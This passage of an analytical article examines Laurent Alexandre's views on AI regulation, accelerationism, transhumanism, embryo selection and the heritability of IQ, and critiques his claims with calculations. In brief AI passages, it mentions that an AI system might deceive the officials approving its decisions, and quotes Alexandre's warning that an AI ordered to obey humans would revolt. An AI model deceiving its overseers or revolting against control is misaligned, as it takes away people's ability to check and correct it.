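His own forecast makes the permission rule hard to apply. If AI does overtake almost everyone in 2027, an official who understands how it works may still be unable to judge whether its hospital budget is better than the alternatives, and will be tempted to approve whatever it recommends. The rule would stop plainly bad decisions but not subtle errors or deliberate deception by the system. AI agents are also useful because they make hundreds of small choices without supervision. A workable rule would have to specify which choices need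 human permission, and dismissing officials would not settle that.

The limit on self-improvement has a different weakness. No French president could impose it on the leading developers, who are American and Chinese. Alexandre recognised this difficulty in a book from the ChatGPT period, where he wrote that regulating such a force would require international cooperation, but that the world was at war and each bloc would use AI to manipulate its adversaries and build cyberweapons. The question is also becoming more urgent. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts that after the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that AI might soon automate much of scientific research, including research on AI.

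These limits complicate the description of Alexandre as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed faster or opposes slowing it down. An overview of French AI policy called him that during France's 2024 snap election, on the same forum where the 2100 date appeared. The overview's author expected him to become the Rassemblement National's main AI adviser if the party won, and to push for more investment and less attention to safety. The party did not win a majority.

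One reader of the overview doubted the label because Alexandre accepted some of the arguments about AI risk, and saw him as a typical French *polémiste* who cares more about flair than consistency. Another commenter had read *La Guerre des intelligences* and thought the label fitted. They said that in 2017 Alexandre did not consider that people might choose not to build AGI, and wanted his own side to have it before its rivals. He did write that humanity would have to set a maximum speed for deploying AI, and that this would be very hard. The commenter also found a warning that an AI ordered to obey people would see them as colonisers and revolt. By 2026 Alexandre wanted AI to ask permission, so he has either dropped the warning or decided that the revolt is worth risking.

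The label suited him better in 2017 than it does now, because his opposition to uncontrolled self-improvement means he wants to slow the most dangerous part of AI research. In November 2026 he complained that society was adapting to AI too slowly, and his most urgent demands were for officials and universities to catch up. He was calling for faster adoption, which does not necessarily mean building more powerful models faster.

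In the forum comment about 2100, the commenter argued that Alexandre focused on helping people work with AI because he thought AGI was so far away, and that anyone who expected it sooner should regard him as an accelerationist. Alexandre now expects it sooner himself, so the argument counts against him. If his dates are right, the few years he wants France to spend adapting are also the only years left to make AI safe.

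## Is he a transhumanist, and why did geneticists object?

Alexandre is in substance a transhumanist about intelligence, though he usually presents enhancement as something AI will force on people and has said he regrets part of it. The geneticists objected instead to popular claims about genes and intelligence, which Alexandre was using to argue that schools can do little for less able children.

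### What he predicts and what he wants

The philosopher Olivier Rey, in his lecture for Institut Diderot, describes transhumanism as the belief that human enhancement is both possible and highly desirable. Alexandre has rarely doubted that it is possible. According to the profile in Le Quotidien du Médecin, he has no doubt that technology will lead to embryo selection, "positive eugenics", greater mental and physical powers, and even thousand-year lifespans.

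To live a thousand years on average, people would need a yearly risk of death that stayed at one in a thousand. A French person faces roughly that risk at about 40, and dozens of times that risk by 80. Medicine would therefore have to stop the body from ageing, not just cure one disease after another. No treatment has done that in humans, and the longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122. The forecast also cannot be proved wrong within the lifetime of anyone who hears it.

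He is less consistent about whether enhancement is desirable. In his 2016 dialogue with Besnier, he said that people would go further because they could. He asked whether anyone in 2080 would jail the blind for wanting an artificial retina better than a natural one, and pointed out that a vaccinated person is already enhanced. Yet in the same chapter he called the return of eugenics a political bomb that nobody had noticed, and said he was sorry about it. In his interview with Le Quotidien du médecin, he forecast immortality but distanced himself from transhumanist ideas and called the technology companies entering medicine "barbarians". He has reportedly described himself as torn but "plutôt un bio progressiste", more or less a bioprogressive.

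His statements from 2023 are hard to reconcile. Fondation Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, the proceedings of a colloquium held that June, reports him as saying that brain enhancement is not a viable solution for humanity's future, but also that superintelligence would justify using the brain implants that Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing. The text also sets out the Rassemblement National's position on bioethics, so an editor may have adjusted his words to suit the hosts. A few months later, in Revue Politique, he wrote that a right to a high IQ would become as obvious as equality between men and women, and that brain development, not income, should be universal. His call for universal brain development is a demand, which makes him a transhumanist by Rey's definition.

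### His case for cleverer children

Alexandre's argument starts from competition with machines. In a 2015 article for Le Monde, which Gènéthique summarised, he predicted that anxiety about AI would lead most parents to accept brain enhancement for their children as soon as it was available. In his 2023 article, he says he thinks parents will combine choosing or editing embryos with acting on the brain electronically after birth. He wrote that education would become a branch of medicine from 2040.

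He also argues from equality, asking whether elites could deny the yellow vests cleverer children. He expects the elites of 2050 to support enhancement out of self-interest, for fear that less gifted people will destroy the social order, just as the bourgeoisie imposed vaccination and hygiene because the microbes of the poor threatened them. But rich families are safer when poor families are vaccinated too, whereas a clever child gains an advantage from being cleverer than others, so rich parents would have a reason to keep the technology to themselves.

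He cites screening for Down's syndrome as evidence that society has already accepted the principle. He told Besnier that France was on a "eugenic slide" without having noticed, since 97% of Down's cases ended in a medical termination. The figure can only refer to cases diagnosed before birth, because babies with the condition are still born in France. He said he did not treat this collective decision as trivial, and he described people with Down's syndrome as gentle and free of suffering. He also said, wrongly, that they have a normal life expectancy; it is about 60 in rich countries.

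From there, he reasoned that parents who reject a fetus with an abnormality would soon choose the best of several embryos, and would find it less disturbing because the embryos would be in a dish. He also thought abortion law could not stop parents from selecting for traits. In an interview with Gènéthique, he noted that a woman could end an early pregnancy because the child would not have blue eyes, and the authorities could not intervene. He expected blood tests that read a fetus's entire genome to become widespread before 2025, but by then routine tests in France still looked mainly for extra chromosomes.

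Jacques Testart, the biologist who helped produce France's first test-tube baby, debated Alexandre in the magazine La Vie in June 2018. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) reports that Alexandre distinguished "negative" eugenics, which examines an embryo before deciding whether to implant it, from "positive" eugenics, which picks among several embryos or alters their DNA. Testart answered that embryo selection does both at once, and that having many embryos outside the body makes it far more eugenic than abortion. Testart's argument is stronger, since anyone who ranks ten embryos and implants one has also rejected nine. But it also makes Alexandre's prediction more plausible, because a clinic that already tests embryos for disease needs only a different score to rank them by intelligence.

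Embryo selection still faces a large practical obstacle. It requires hormone injections, egg collection and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), whereas a woman who is already pregnant can have a blood test. Alexandre partly acknowledged this when he said that parents would accept the method once doctors had controlled the last side effects of IVF.

He argues that national bans will not hold. French couples already go abroad for surrogacy and return with a child whom the state has to accept, and he expected couples to do the same for enhancement. In a 2017 debate in Le Figaro Magazine, reported by Gènéthique, he called for international rules to prevent "transhumanist nomadism", though he doubts that China would respect them. In a poll he cites, 13% of French respondents approved of raising children's IQ by intervening on the fetus, compared with 39% of Chinese respondents and about half of young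 Chinese.

In the same poll, about six in ten Chinese respondents did not approve. A Chinese court also jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for his part in creating gene-edited babies, so Beijing can stop this kind of work when it wants to. Alexandre's point about travel is better supported. He is less careful with American opinion. He told the 2023 colloquium that the United States had swung massively towards eugenics since ChatGPT, because 38% of Americans now favoured selecting a baby genetically to help it enter a good university, but a single poll cannot show that opinion has changed.

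France may be moving slightly toward the wider embryo screening that Alexandre predicted. Gènéthique's *Et si la présence de cellules aneuploïdes au sein d'un embryon pouvait* (2026) notes that several deputies want to legalise DPI-A, which checks IVF embryos for the wrong number of chromosomes. But the test cannot rank healthy embryos by intelligence.

### The statement in Le Monde

Le Monde published the scientists' statement in April 2018. According to Biopolitical Times' *French scientists call for stop to "fake news" about genetics and intelligence*, the signatories worked in genetics, neurobiology, and the history and sociology of science. They protested against pseudoscientific claims linking genes to intelligence, particularly claims about social class, ethnicity and gender. They wrote that, apart from the harmful effects of certain genetic anomalies, research had identified no variant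 that undoubtedly caused differences in thought or behaviour through a strictly biological chain.

The passage that Biopolitical Times translated does not name Alexandre. It accuses "scientists claiming to represent the current state of knowledge" of a breach of ethics, a description that poorly fits a surgeon turned businessman. Le Quotidien du Médecin nevertheless presented the statement as a protest against his remarks on the heritability of intelligence, and reported that Axel Kahn had signed it with twenty researchers. The newspaper also called Alexandre a "propagandiste", in quotation marks but without clear attribution. Kahn is the most likely source, since the newspaper had just quoted him calling Alexandre an ardent champion of transhumanism. *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* (Rey, 2020) also calls Alexandre "le propagandiste".

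Five years after the statement, Alexandre in effect rejected it, writing in Revue Politique that DNA determines more than 50% of our intelligence. He argued that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had attributed inequality at school mainly to family culture, had reversed cause and effect. The children of the bourgeoisie read well because of the genes they inherit, he wrote, not because there are books in the house. He cited Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London, and quoted the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus as saying that the most socially disadvantaged people are on average also the most genetically disadvantaged.

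### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. People easily confuse it with heredity. In *L'héritabilité*, Dominique de Vienne uses the number of ears a mammal has to explain the difference. Genes control that number, so the trait is hereditary, but its heritability is zero because the few exceptions result from accidents.

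De Vienne, a quantitative geneticist, rebuts almost exactly the sentence that Alexandre would write. If half of our intelligence were due to our genes, cancelling the effects of all the genes that influence IQ would cut it by half, which is absurd. Heritability describes differences between people, so it cannot be used to split one person's IQ of 120 into 60 points from DNA and 60 from school.

Alexandre sometimes gets this right. He wrote in the 2023 article that 64% of our differences in reading ability are genetic in origin, which is a proper statement about variation, whether or not the figure is correct. But he wrongly concludes that school therefore counts for little. A reform that raised every child's IQ by ten points would be one of the greatest successes in the history of education, yet it would leave the differences between the children and the heritability unchanged.

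A good school system can even raise heritability. Suppose the standard deviation of IQ is 15, so the variance, which is its square, is 225, and genes and environment each account for half of it, or 112.5. If better schools in poor areas then remove half of the environmental part, the total variance falls to about 169 while the genetic part stays at 112.5, so heritability rises from 50% to 67%. School would have caused this increase, but Alexandre would read it as further proof that school is powerless.

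De Vienne adds that human heritability figures are unreliable, because relatives share homes and habits as well as genes. To remove this bias, researchers would have to place children in random families soon after birth, as breeders do with animals. Twin studies reduce the problem by comparing identical twins with non-identical ones, and they find that IQ is substantially heritable. But the case against Alexandre doesn't depend on a low figure, because the ten-point reform would work just as well if heritability were 80%.

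### Comparing races and nations

Heritability within a population cannot explain why that population differs from another. De Vienne points out that diet and living conditions change a population's average height, and that average IQ is linked to the rate of schooling. Two countries could have identical genes and a heritability of 60% each, and still differ by ten points in average IQ because one kept its children in school longer.

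Alexandre treats average IQ as a source of national power. He told Besnier that countries willing to enhance children's brains could gain a considerable geopolitical advantage, and that the eugenic ones would "quickly become the masters". This prediction about a future technology does not depend on why countries differ today. But anyone who uses Plomin's figures to explain a gap between today's national averages is making the error de Vienne describes. Averages also change too fast for genes to be the main cause. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that Norwegian men's scores rose and then fell over a few decades, and that the same pattern appeared between brothers.

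In March 2018 the Harvard geneticist David Reich argued in the New York Times that scientists could no longer ignore average genetic differences between populations. In a reply reprinted in CIFPR's *ARMÉNIE 24 AVRIL, anniversaire de la mise à feu et à sang*, Alexandre repeated that genes account for nearly two thirds of differences in intellect, but he fiercely opposed opening a debate on race and IQ. He wrote that racists would exploit the comparisons and that scientists should, as an exception, put the equality of all human groups before scientific truth.

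His fear was reasonable. A January 2023 Le Monde article, which Amnesty International republished in Belgium, describes how the racist killer Payton Gendron cited respected genomic studies of intelligence and schooling alongside marginal work. But the way Alexandre defends equality concedes too much, because it suggests that science has found an unpleasant truth about race and IQ that decent people should keep quiet. The geneticists have a better answer, which doesn't require anyone to keep quiet. His figures concern differences between individuals within a population, so they are no evidence about the cause of any gap between groups.

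### How much cleverer would the child be?

Embryo selection relies on a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. In May 2017, a few months before Alexandre published *La Guerre des intelligences*, an international team compared the genomes of 78,000 people and linked 52 genes to intelligence, 40 of them for the first time. Pieuvre reported that the correlations explained only 5% of the variation in test scores.

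If a genetic score explained 5% of the variance in IQ, parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 3.6 IQ points on average. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the part the score predicts has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. Scores vary half as much, measured by variance, among embryos from the same couple as among unrelated people, which lowers the figure to about 2.4 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying the two gives about 3.6 points.

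The expected gain is E(n) × 15 × √(r²/2), where n is the number of embryos, E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, and r² is the share of IQ variation the score predicts.

| Embryos | Score predicts 5% | Score predicts 10% | Score predicts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
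| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |

Real couples would gain less. Many IVF patients never have ten usable embryos, and the best one may fail to implant. A score can also pick up family background, because parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books or a quieter home. That helps it distinguish between children from different families, but not between siblings. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above the average.

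Alexandre told Besnier that embryo selection could raise a country's IQ by 60 points within a few decades, citing the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considers gains of that size, but only after about five successive generations of choosing one embryo in ten. To fit those generations into a few decades, scientists would have to make eggs and sperm in the laboratory from each generation's embryonic stem cells, a procedure no clinic offers. The paper estimates a gain of 11.5 points from one round with ten embryos, assuming a far better genetic score than any available at the time. Even with such a score, gaining 60 points in one round would take something like a quadrillion embryos.

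Companies promise more than the 2017 science could deliver, but far less than Alexandre's figure. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American start-up Heliospect Genomics was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula above, its score would have to predict at least 13% of the variation in IQ, and do so equally well among siblings. In 2025 another American company, Nucleus Genomics, began selling IVF couples embryo comparisons that included IQ. By November 2026 Herasight had added a predictor of major depression, according to Gènéthique's *PMA : une entreprise propose un nouvel outil de tri des embryons* (2026). Socialter's *Génétique : derrière les promesses de bébé sur mesure, un projet suprémaciste ?* (2026) calls the promise of cleverer babies a scientific swindle backed by a supremacist ideology. "Swindle" seems too strong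 for a company that honestly states a small gain, but it is fair for anyone who sells a guaranteed gifted child.

So Alexandre was right that firms would sell this and that some parents would pay. But a gain of 3.6 IQ points is far too small for his goal, which is for the school of 2050 to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT. It would take an average child from 100 to 103.6, and he put GPT-4 at 155.

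### Olivier Rey's objection

Rey debated Alexandre at the colloquium in Paris on 19 June 2023. The Patriots for Europe Foundation, also named Identité et Démocratie in the proceedings, hosted the event, and Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a Rassemblement National deputy, moderated. The foundation introduces Alexandre by recalling his 2019 L'Express article, in which he called Marine Le Pen the party leader with the most advanced thinking on biotechnology and cognitive science.

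Rey does not take transhumanism's most spectacular promises seriously. He worries about the dependence that comes with more ordinary technology. In the debate he described two opposing dangers. A country that falls behind in AI will be at the mercy of others, as China was in the nineteenth century, but one that relies on AI for everything will produce people whose abilities waste away from disuse. He quoted the poet Louis Aragon, who feared that humans would lose each organ as progress took over its function, and might end up as amoebas.

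Rey therefore wanted to keep children away from AI until they had developed their own minds, especially their capacity for attention. Alexandre protested that Rey had misunderstood him. He wanted children to have broad general knowledge and to learn to use AI tools well, because narrow technical knowledge would soon lose its value and no one would be able to work without AI. Their positions were closer than they sounded, and they disagreed mainly about whether children should first develop their minds or learn to use AI.

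Rey's argument is much stronger against implants than against embryo selection. A chip that stores information for its owner might well weaken the owner's memory. But a child born from a selected embryo would have no chip to rely on, and would still have to learn to read and concentrate like any other child.

In the earlier book, Besnier called Alexandre's attachment to IQ a fetish from another age and denied that raising people's measurable performance was the same as improving humanity. Alexandre replied that, like it or not, Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon were already shaping the humanity of tomorrow. This prediction didn't answer Besnier's question about what was worth wanting.
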